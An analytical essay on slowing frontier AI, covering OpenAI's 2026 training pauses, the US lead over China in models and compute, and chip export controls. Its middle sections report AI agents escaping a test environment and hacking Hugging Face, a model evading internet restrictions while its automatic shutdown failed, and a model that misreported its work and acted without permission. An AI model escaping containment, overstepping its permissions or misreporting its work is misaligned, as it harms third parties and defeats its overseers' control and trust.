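Amodei's case for staying at the frontier is that a careful company can make the others more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei calls this a "race to the top". Many people have joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason, and writes that once a few have, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Other companies can also copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

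On this view, a company that pauses long enough to fall behind loses some of its ability to improve other companies' behavior. Amodei thinks a company in second or third place can still influence the others, but less than the leader can. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A careful leader might persuade its competitors to test their models better while also pushing them to build dangerous ones sooner. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on the size of both effects, which we can't determine from stories about recruitment.

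The best evidence beyond those stories is the spread of safety frameworks. When Anthropic (2026) announced its revised policy, it wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months of its first one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, counts eleven other companies with such frameworks and traces parts of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act to these frameworks.

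The timing fits Amodei's account, but the companies may also have been responding to the same outside pressure. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic credited the idea to the researcher Paul Christiano and the evaluation group ARC Evals, and mentioned policy proposals emerging in Britain, the European Union and the United States. Those evaluators and governments could influence other companies without Anthropic's help. Many companies later promised to write such policies as part of an international agreement in Seoul. The LessWrong commenter who found Anthropic's presentation misleading still thought its policy had probably been a substantial catalyst, which seems fair.

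Publishing a framework requires little sacrifice, though, particularly if it contains a clause about competitors, so the spread of frameworks does not show that other companies would copy a larger sacrifice, such as a long delay. Anthropic's promise to learn from its competitors is similarly limited. If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises a serious effort to match it but does not commit to delaying a model to do so.

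Companies can also copy a competitor that weakens its policy. GovAI discusses the fear that others will weaken their own frameworks now that Anthropic has changed its policy. That fear is worth taking seriously if the 2023 policy raised standards across the industry, since the same pressures would now lower them.

### What happened when companies stopped

Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the commercial race in chatbots began. Anthropic offered Claude to the public in March 2023, and by then the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Its restraint delayed one product by about a year and did not prevent the race. Anthropic still became one of the leading developers, despite losing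 its head start.

OpenAI first paused some of its training in August 2026. In July, its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and developers reward successful attempts. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time of the announcement, so it was delayed by more than two weeks.

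Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported in Fortune that OpenAI continued smaller training runs and work on customer products during the pause. Forlini also reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of development over safety, and that its framework committed it to pause at the Critical level. This commitment therefore seems to have had some effect, even though no competitor had agreed to stop. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July had conceded that no company could realistically slow down alone, but within weeks OpenAI did so, though briefly and in only part of its work. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, still told reporters that the industry should start building tools to coordinate pacing across laboratories and countries.

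The stop led OpenAI to isolate risky training runs more strictly from the internet and from its other systems, and to monitor many more of those runs. OpenAI estimated that monitoring would require roughly 20 additional units of compute for every 100 used to run the monitored models. Unlike the two-week pause, this extra compute use continues for as long as the monitoring does. If competitors do not also devote compute to monitoring, OpenAI is left with a small but lasting disadvantage.

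The new safeguards from August soon failed in part, because they made it easier to notice an escape but not to end one. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), drawing on OpenAI's incident report, describes how a research model got around its internet restrictions on September 20 and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, well within the 30-minute target the company had set in August. But the automatic shutdown did not work, and nobody ended the run by hand for two and a half hours.

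OpenAI then halted training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models. The halt began in the week before September 28, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, which dates the escape to September 2, reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on October 1, after barring frontier training runs from the internet. The halt therefore lasted less than two weeks.

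Three weeks after the restart, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. In September, Amodei had committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access and urged governments to require the same of its competitors. OpenAI had by then told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents and had plenty of its own reasons to invite scrutiny, so the outside testing there is not clear evidence of a race to the top.

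On September 28, while training was still halted, OpenAI also cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported in the Wall Street Journal that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less safe in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI decided to focus on the safety of later models, which it expected to be even more capable.

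This was a larger sacrifice than a pause in training, because OpenAI gave up a product it had expected to start selling within weeks. But restraint was unusually easy in this case, because the model's safety problems were also commercial problems. Customers do not want an agent that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions. Holding back a model that served its users well but endangered everyone else would be a harder test of restraint. OpenAI's training halts have a similar weakness as evidence, because they followed break-ins that had already embarrassed the company.

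None of the 2026 stops was long enough to show whether rivals catch up. The two training halts together lasted less than a month. Even if OpenAI had stopped all its research during them, a competitor that kept to its schedule would have gained only that much time, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in release dates. The delay to the largest run may have mattered more, but its effect would appear in later models, mixed with the effects of OpenAI's other changes.

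Competitors' releases in those weeks cannot show whether they responded to the pauses by racing harder. Developers plan and train a major model over months, so anything released in August or September was well under way before OpenAI paused. Market share is not much more informative, because OpenAI kept selling its existing models, and a customer who left that autumn might have been worried by the break-ins rather than disappointed by the delay. A real test of the argument would require a leading company to pause for longer than its lead, and no company has done that.

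## A national slowdown and the American lead over China

When one American company slows down alone, other American companies are best placed to overtake it. A national rule would bind all of them. China is the only other country with well-funded laboratories pursuing the frontier, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), so the main danger of a national slowdown is that a Chinese developer takes the lead. How much the United States can slow down before that happens depends on how big its lead is and what it consists of.

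### The surgical pause

In a surgical pause, as Scott Alexander describes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, the leader keeps developing until just before AI becomes dangerous, then stops for slightly less time than its rival needs to catch up. In his example, the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years behind, so the West can pause for 1.9999 years. Pausing late gives safety researchers advanced models to study. The leader doesn't need anyone else's agreement, since only it has to pause.

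Alexander acknowledges that the leader may not know when dangerous AI is close or how long its lead is. It could pause too late to prevent a disaster, or overestimate its lead and still be paused when the rival overtakes it. Supporters of the idea therefore recommend large safety margins, with the pause starting earlier and ending sooner than the best estimates suggest. A two-year lead leaves room for such margins, but with a three-month lead they might use up most of the pause.

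In September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building its own successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's forecast, but if it is roughly right, the moment for a surgical pause is close, and the size of the American lead over China has become a practical question.

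### The lead in months

Analysts usually measure a lead in months by taking a rival's best model and finding out when the leader first had one as good. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On December 3, the best of them was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same benchmark score 93 days earlier. When Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4, the gap was 64 days. A gap measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, so estimates made a month apart can differ by a month even if neither side has sped up or slowed down.

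Other estimates vary more widely. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026 on its index of general capability. The lag in hacking ability was longer. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that the leading open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months before. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute measured a gap of 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

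Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the American lead over China at six to nine months. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts it at only two or three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14.

Estimates of the lead based on released models can be wrong in either direction. American companies may have better models that they have not released, which would make the true lead longer. Chinese companies may too, which would make it shorter, and Anthropic reports that they seem to be moving from open-weight releases to keeping their best models proprietary. In planning a complete stop, the low estimates deserve more weight, because a government that plans for a nine-month lead when it has only three months will lose the lead.

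### Parrack's case for pacing

A lead in months measures how good each side's models are, but not how quickly each side can improve them. Compute may matter more for the speed of improvement. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organization Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage is its compute and that this makes pacing feasible. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China. Other estimates are similar. Wang gives a ratio of seven to one, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives ten to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) attributes 77% of the compute it counts to the United States and 12% to China, a ratio of about 6.4 to one.

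National totals include the compute of many companies, so Parrack also compares individual laboratories. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. With more compute, a laboratory can run more experiments at once and use more AI systems as researchers, but research does not speed up in proportion because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that if the two laboratories' models are equally capable, the American laboratory's research is about 1.9 times as fast. That is close to the square root of 3.5, so as a rule of thumb, quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research.

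If both laboratories devote the same share of their compute to research, the American one could match the Chinese one's speed with 1/3.5, or 29%, of its current research compute and put the other 71% into safety and security. If it instead used twice as much research compute as the Chinese laboratory, it would advance about 1.4 times as fast under the square-root rule and extend its lead, with 43% of its research compute left for safety.

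Parrack adds that pacing might not slow development much overall, because accidents also cause delays, as OpenAI's did in 2026. This is a fair argument for mild pacing, but a year-long slowdown would lose more time than it saved by preventing accidents, unless racing caused much worse accidents than it has so far.

Pacing also leaves companies free to use the models they already have. Parrack argues that if the two countries' models became equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and military. If China put half of its one unit of compute into research and the United States matched that amount from its nine, the United States would have 8.5 units left for other uses and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. That would be a considerable advantage if the two countries' models were similar, but a smaller one if China's were much better.

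Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a slowdown that we can check against Parrack's figures. Companies would disclose how they divide their compute, an independent auditor would verify the disclosures, and a cap would limit the share that goes into making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, so they argue that governments should use it to set up something more durable.

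In Larsen and Dean's example, a company initially spends 64% of its compute on research to make models more capable. Capping that share at 15% would leave it with 23% of its original research compute, slightly less than the 29% it needs to keep up with the Chinese laboratory. By the square-root rule, its speed would fall from 1.9 times the laboratory's to 0.92 times. Its lead would then shrink by about 0.08 months every month, so a three-month lead would last about three years.

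The table below repeats this calculation for other cases. The 5% cap comes from the August proposal by the AI Futures Project, where Larsen and Dean work. A month of lead means a month of work for the Chinese laboratory at its own speed, and the laboratory is assumed to copy nothing from its American rival.

| Slowdown in the United States | American speed (Chinese speed = 1) | Three-month lead lasts | Nine-month lead lasts |
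|---|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | 0 | 3 months | 9 months |
| 5% cap | 0.53 | 6 months | 19 months |
| 15% cap | 0.92 | 37 months | 112 months |
| 15% cap, Chinese laboratory doubles its compute | 0.65 | 9 months | 26 months |
| 15% cap, Chinese laboratory has equal compute | 0.48 | 6 months | 17 months |

The longest times in the table should not be taken literally, because they depend on both speeds staying constant for years while AI transforms how research works. But the calculation shows why pacing and pausing need separate arguments. A leader that keeps even a quarter of its research going may hold its position far longer than one that stops, as long as its rival does not get many more chips.

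### Pooled compute, failing controls and misjudged leads

Parrack considers three ways the advantage could fail. One is that China might pool its compute in a single program while American companies keep competing with each other. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that concentrated compute matters more than national totals. It also argues that China already has enough chips to match training runs of about 100,000 processors and may be able to keep up at several times that size.

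How serious this is depends on the Chinese counterpart's share of all Chinese compute, which neither of Parrack's ratios provides. If it holds a quarter, the leading American laboratory has 3.5 × 0.25, or about 0.9 times China's total, and a program that pooled all Chinese compute would be slightly larger. If it holds half, the American laboratory has 1.75 times China's total and would stay ahead. Complete pooling would be a serious sacrifice for China because it would leave no chips to serve customers. American companies would find it hard to respond by pooling their own chips, since even coordinating the pace of development is legally difficult without government support, as Amodei notes. CSIS expects a single frontier model to need millions of processors by 2030 if current trends continue, which would make pooling a less effective answer to a shortage.

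Export controls might also fail. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* examined the published weights of Chinese models for traces of their random initial values, which differ slightly depending on the type of chip that generated them. Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group released from April 2026 onward matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. The match suggests, but does not prove, that the models were also trained on Blackwell chips, and it does not show how many chips each company has.

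Washington might also relax the controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes American policy in December 2026 as divided between bargaining over the controls and enforcing them robustly, and expects something in between. In the last two rows of the table, a three-month lead under a 15% cap would last about three years at today's compute ratio, but only nine months if the Chinese laboratory doubled its compute. A government that slows its own companies therefore depends more on chip controls than one that lets them race.

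The United States could also lose its lead by misjudging how close China is. The estimates above range from two to nine months, and a Chinese company that keeps its best model private could catch up before anyone outside noticed. A cap has an advantage over a pause because companies under a cap still have research teams and training runs that they can expand when a rival gets close. But turning extra compute into a better model takes time. If AI is doing much of the research by then, a rival that gets slightly ahead may also pull away faster than it caught up.

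### Distillation and theft

Recent history does not fit well with Parrack's estimate. If American laboratories do research nearly twice as fast as Chinese ones, their lead should be growing, but AISI found that the cyber gap narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) combined, yet Z.ai produced a model only 6 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks. Parrack expects compute to matter more as AI takes over more of the research, so the past may be a poor guide. Compute may also speed up research less than Parrack thinks, or Chinese companies may have been copying a good deal of American work.

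One way to copy a stronger model is distillation, in which a developer sends it a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and avoids much of the cost of discovering how to get such answers. Anthropic blames large-scale distillation and loopholes in the chip controls for how close Chinese companies have stayed to American ones. It thinks that action against both might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months.

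Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress distillation because it sells some of the models that others want to copy, but the American government shares the concern. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported in September that federal agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts also credited the companies' own gains in efficiency. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) listed a crackdown on distillation among the pressures that could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. If the gap widens, it will be hard to separate the effect of the crackdown from that of the chip shortage.

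Theft is faster and more complete than distillation. Someone who copies a model's weights has the model itself, even if its developer never released it. Distillation works only on models that outsiders can query, so a company can protect a model from it by withholding access, but that doesn't stop a spy or a hacker. Stolen notes on training methods can also help the thief build the next model. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight, and warns that frontier laboratories, without help, are not on track to protect themselves against a state. A thief would still need chips to run a stolen model at scale, so the American advantage in deployment would remain.

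Copying can erase a lead whether or not anyone slows down, which weakens the case for racing. A company that races ahead with poor security also helps its rivals build their models. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and less advanced algorithms to steal. Gan's model has the same effect, since a follower progresses partly by picking up the leader's ideas. Parrack adds that pacing would give laboratories time to improve their security.

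However, a theft does more damage during a pause. A company that is still developing can start rebuilding its lead the day after a rival steals its best model, but if it has stopped, the rival catches up and then moves ahead. A country that wants to spend its lead on a long pause should therefore secure its models first, or at least begin with a slowdown mild enough to reverse.

### The American dispute in 2026

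The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July wanted an international effort and did not ask the United States to slow down by itself. The Institute for Progress (IFP) counted more than 1,300 signatories. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for IFP, Fist, Khan and colleagues assessed the employees' claims and found empirical support for rapid progress toward fully automated AI research. IFP recommended that the government use its existing AI dialogue with China to draft guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance, and that Congress make sure companies can build data centers in America. The United States could do all of this without giving up any of its lead.

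Amodei's September essay went further. It proposes three steps, not necessarily in strict order. The first is to give outside evaluators employee-like access, as Anthropic has promised to do. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law is an obstacle. The third is to seek coordination with authoritarian governments as far as compliance can be verified. Amodei believes coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also called for pacing that month.

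In November, Amodei outlined legislation consisting of risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei also wants to keep the chip controls, which makes sense on Parrack's figures because the controls preserve the compute advantage that pacing uses up. Keeping the controls may be harder to reconcile with Amodei's hope of cooperating with China. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

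President Trump, House Speaker Mike Johnson and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, replied that slowing down would hand the race to China. Amodei largely shares their aim of keeping the United States ahead. Anthropic had warned in May that a close race would press companies to release models without prudent safety measures and make governments reluctant to regulate. Wang also wants the United States to pull further ahead, but thinks that Americans must first settle their fears about AI. The administration opposes a slowdown but has supported some precautions. Amodei credits it with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and with an accord that encourages the industry to take steps similar to embedded evaluators.

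The reply is persuasive against a long pause by the United States alone, because even the higher estimates put the American lead at less than a year. It is weaker against a cap on research compute, which might reduce the lead only slightly if the chip controls hold and laboratories can keep their models from being copied. Asia Society argues that the AI race has no finish line after which one country is all-powerful, and that rivals will reproduce whatever the leader builds, as the Soviet Union did four years after the first American nuclear weapons. If so, the United States could recover from falling a few months behind.

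The two sides also disagree about what a slowdown would achieve. Parrack assumes that pacing is a good idea on safety grounds and asks only whether the American lead is large enough to allow it. Someone who thinks AI is unlikely to escape control has little reason to give up any of the lead, even if the country could easily spare it.

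## How far chip controls have limited China's computing power

Parrack's case for pacing and the objection that chip controls backfire both depend on the controls leaving Chinese developers with much less compute than they would otherwise have. If smuggling and foreign data centers fully replaced the lost compute, the controls would do little to protect the American lead, and China would have little reason to react to them, except for fear of stricter ones.

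### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The first broad controls came on October 7, 2022. According to *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), they covered advanced chips, computers that contain them and certain chipmaking equipment. BIS is the part of the Commerce Department that administers American export controls.

For their first year, the rules did little to limit Chinese companies' chip purchases. They restricted chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia sold China two models, the A800 and H800, with slower connections but roughly the same arithmetic speed as its best products. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 237,000 of these before BIS restricted both models in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about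 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but a lot of memory bandwidth, making it better suited to running models than to training them. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s. The controls have therefore substantially limited China's purchases of the best training chips only since late 2023, and Chinese progress before then is poor evidence of their effects.

In December 2024, BIS again tightened its rules on chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. It also added 140 organizations to the Entity List, the law firm Kelley Drye reported in *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*. Exporters need a license to supply anyone on that list.

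U.S. policy then changed several times. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, but in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. BIS began requiring licenses for the H20 in April and lifted the restriction in July, but Beijing then restricted H20 imports. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing license applications for the much faster H200 case by case instead of denying them all. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) lists some of the conditions: exporters had to show that the sales would not come at the expense of American buyers, and the chips had to be independently tested in the United States.

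Few Chinese companies seem likely to benefit from Nvidia's H200 chips soon. *China's AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China despite holding some licenses, and that Beijing has withheld approval for about 600,000 of them to enter from Hong Kong.

### Four sources of compute

Analysts measure compute in H100 equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip from 2022. A chip that does half as many operations per second as an H100 counts as half an H100 equivalent. ChinaTalk used this measure in early 2026 to estimate how much compute Chinese companies had from each source.

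| Source | H100 equivalents | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 32% |
| Rented data centers abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a companion article with the same main title, Corvino instead estimated how much compute China would need to train its models and serve their users, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two analysts compared results only after finishing, so their agreement is some reassurance about the total. It does not confirm the shares, and the ranges for smuggled and rented compute are very wide.

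The table counts 1.5 million H20s as only 224,000 H100s, but ChinaTalk thinks an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running a finished model. Chinese companies therefore probably have more compute for serving customers than the table suggests, and less for training.

Rented compute also makes up a large share in other estimates. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, told Kok and colleagues that overseas data centers supply roughly 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese companies. Before the November 2026 rule, the Institute for Progress projected that rented compute would grow from about 1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. ServerNews reports that the institute expected China's total to rise from 4.6 million to 8.8 million in 2027. On those figures, the rented share would have risen from 22% to 32%.

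About two thirds of the compute in ChinaTalk's estimate comes from foreign chips, nearly all of them American designs, and the Institute for Progress expected a similar share in 2027. Four years of controls have not cut China off from American technology, but they have changed how Chinese companies get it. Smuggled or rented chips are a less secure supply than chips a company can buy openly.

### How many chips are smuggled

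Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of the compute inside the country, and roughly as much as the American developer xAI had at the time. Nearly 300,000 of these come from specific allegations by prosecutors and journalists. The rest depends mainly on what share of smuggling is detected, for which Epoch AI's central guess is about a quarter, with a range of 10% to 80%.

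Epoch AI notes that its estimate is close to earlier ones, but the estimates are not fully independent. ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 builds on work by the Center for a New American Security, which estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024. Epoch AI also borrowed part of the center's method. If the center misjudged how many chips the average seller handles, the later estimates could share the mistake.

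The figure from the research firm SemiAnalysis is probably higher. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts could run about 1.1 million of them. Newer chips do more work per watt, so including them would raise the total in H100 equivalents.

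SemiAnalysis sells its chip data to subscribers and keeps much of its evidence private, so outsiders cannot fully check its claim. The claim is still compatible with Epoch AI's range, though the two cover different periods. Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis was writing in December 2026.

Some of the public evidence comes from trade statistics. SemiAnalysis points out that China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China. Much of the gap has innocent explanations. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, and the category includes ordinary servers that need no license.

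Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, from Epoch AI, makes a narrower and more informative comparison. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $2.5 billion of servers in the largest American prosecution so far held about 141,000 H100 equivalents. At the same price, the gap of roughly $3 billion in the trade data would buy about 170,000, a quarter of Epoch AI's total for all smuggling routes. This supports the view that smuggling is substantial, but does not show that it is as large as SemiAnalysis believes.

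Smuggling is also hard to tell apart from legal rental. Unemployment Labs found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Chinese models, but these could have come from chips in China or from chips that a Chinese company rented in Malaysia.

### Signs of scarcity

Kok and colleagues report several signs that Chinese companies are short of chips, which would mean they cannot replace everything the controls denied them. DeepSeek and other buyers face waits of more than a year for the latest domestic chips. On November 18, two days after BIS announced new limits on rented compute, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that reduced access could delay a future generation of the company's Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," Lau said. The next day, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for building data centers.

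Both companies were describing what could happen, and executives sometimes blame governments for their own delays. But neither company had much to gain from telling shareholders that its growth was at risk. David Feith, who supports the controls, also notes that before the November rule, leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had named limited access to advanced chips as the major constraint on their ambitions.

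China's shortage of AI chips does not prove that the controls caused it, since demand has grown everywhere and Beijing is responsible for part of the shortage. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong would have added about 13% to the 4.6 million H100 equivalents the Institute for Progress counted. Still, Washington could withhold a large amount of computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s, exported in a single year, would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

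The shortage is visible in China's data centers. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compares Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, with the largest AI data center in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye estimated Horinger's power capacity from the cooling equipment in satellite images and used Huawei's sales to infer which chips it held. They estimate that about 113,000 Huawei chips are running there, with the compute of 81,000 H100s (90% range 36,000 to 141,000), or about 7% of Colossus 2's compute.

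Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Horinger site will reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028. Nvidia's B200 does about 2.5 times the work of an H100, so the same number of B200s would give Horinger roughly 280,000 H100 equivalents, still only a quarter of Colossus 2. Slower chips therefore account for only part of the gap between the two sites. Huawei also has far fewer chips to install.

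Horinger is a fair example of a big Chinese site, since Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. But it contains only Huawei chips, and Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips elsewhere. That is why the national gap, which Parrack estimates at about nine to one, is smaller than the gap between these two sites.

The evidence suggests that the controls leave Chinese developers with considerably less compute than they want, but still enough to train models a few months behind the best American ones.

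### Data centers in Southeast Asia

Chinese companies have rented more and more computing power in foreign data centers since 2022. This is displacement in the strict sense, because the controls stopped work in China and caused it to start elsewhere. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported in May that Alibaba and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, seemed to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. This suggests that distant chips can be used for large training runs, which makes sense because most of the communication in a run is between chips in the same data center. ChinaTalk had doubted that chips so far away would be much use for large runs, because of delays in sending data.

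Renting chips remotely was legal. BIS could have limited it by attaching conditions to chip exports, but according to Carnegie it had not used that power. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that the US government was reviewing the practice by August 2026, after the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew attention to the gap.

Some of these data centers would exist without the controls. ByteDance has many users outside China, and it makes sense to serve them from nearby. But Chinese companies would have less reason to train their best models abroad if they could buy the same chips at home.

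ChinaTalk's figures allow a rough estimate of the leakage rate, meaning the share of the compute blocked by the controls that Chinese companies replaced by renting abroad. The companies had about 1.8 million H100 equivalents at home and rented 1.0 million abroad. The estimate also requires a guess at how much they would have had at home without controls. If the answer is 5 million, a quarter of the world's total at the time, the controls kept out 3.2 million and rental replaced 1.0 million, for a leakage rate of 32%. If it is 4 million, the rate is 47%. The rate would reach 100% only if they would have had no more than the 2.8 million they already used, which is hard to believe given how short of chips they were. All these rates are too high if some of the rental had other causes.

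This displacement is milder than what Belrose predicted a pause would cause. The chips moved, but Alibaba and ByteDance still trained the models, so the work did not shift to less cautious developers. The United States also kept some control over the supply because the data centers needed American chips.

### The November 2026 rule

The United States used that control on November 19, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. It extends the controls from chips that Chinese companies own to chips they rent. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center if they know it will provide a "significant volume" of compute to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The bureau will decide applications case by case.

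Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. That is less than 1% of Horinger's compute and far less than a frontier training run needs. The threshold applies to a single data center or to several linked data centers that operate as one.

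The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies are exempt from this requirement if they meet reporting conditions. The rental limits do not cover commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products. The same chip can run a recommender system or train a language model, so enforcement will depend partly on knowing what rented chips are used for.

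The rule immediately affected new construction. Kok and colleagues report that at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to Southeast Asian customers, and that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center that would serve ByteDance. According to Nanos and colleagues, operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips. Rhodium Group reports that the Commerce Department put seven Southeast Asian organizations on the Entity List on November 23.

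It is too early to say that the rule has reversed the displacement. Data centers that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or face future export restrictions. The government could approve many of those licenses. Even if it approved none, Chinese companies might not bring the work home, because they are short of chips in China too. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, expects companies to compete for domestic compute, with Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu doing best and start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax having to rent from their rivals.

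Losing access to rented compute could greatly slow the growth of China's computing power without stopping it. If rented compute fell to zero and nothing replaced it, the Institute for Progress projection for the end of 2027 would drop from 8.8 million H100 equivalents to 6 million. China's total would then grow by 30% from its 2026 level instead of 91%. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement against rental and smuggling, along with an end to H200 licenses, would widen the American advantage in compute in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. That change implies that Chinese companies would lose about half the compute they would otherwise have had.

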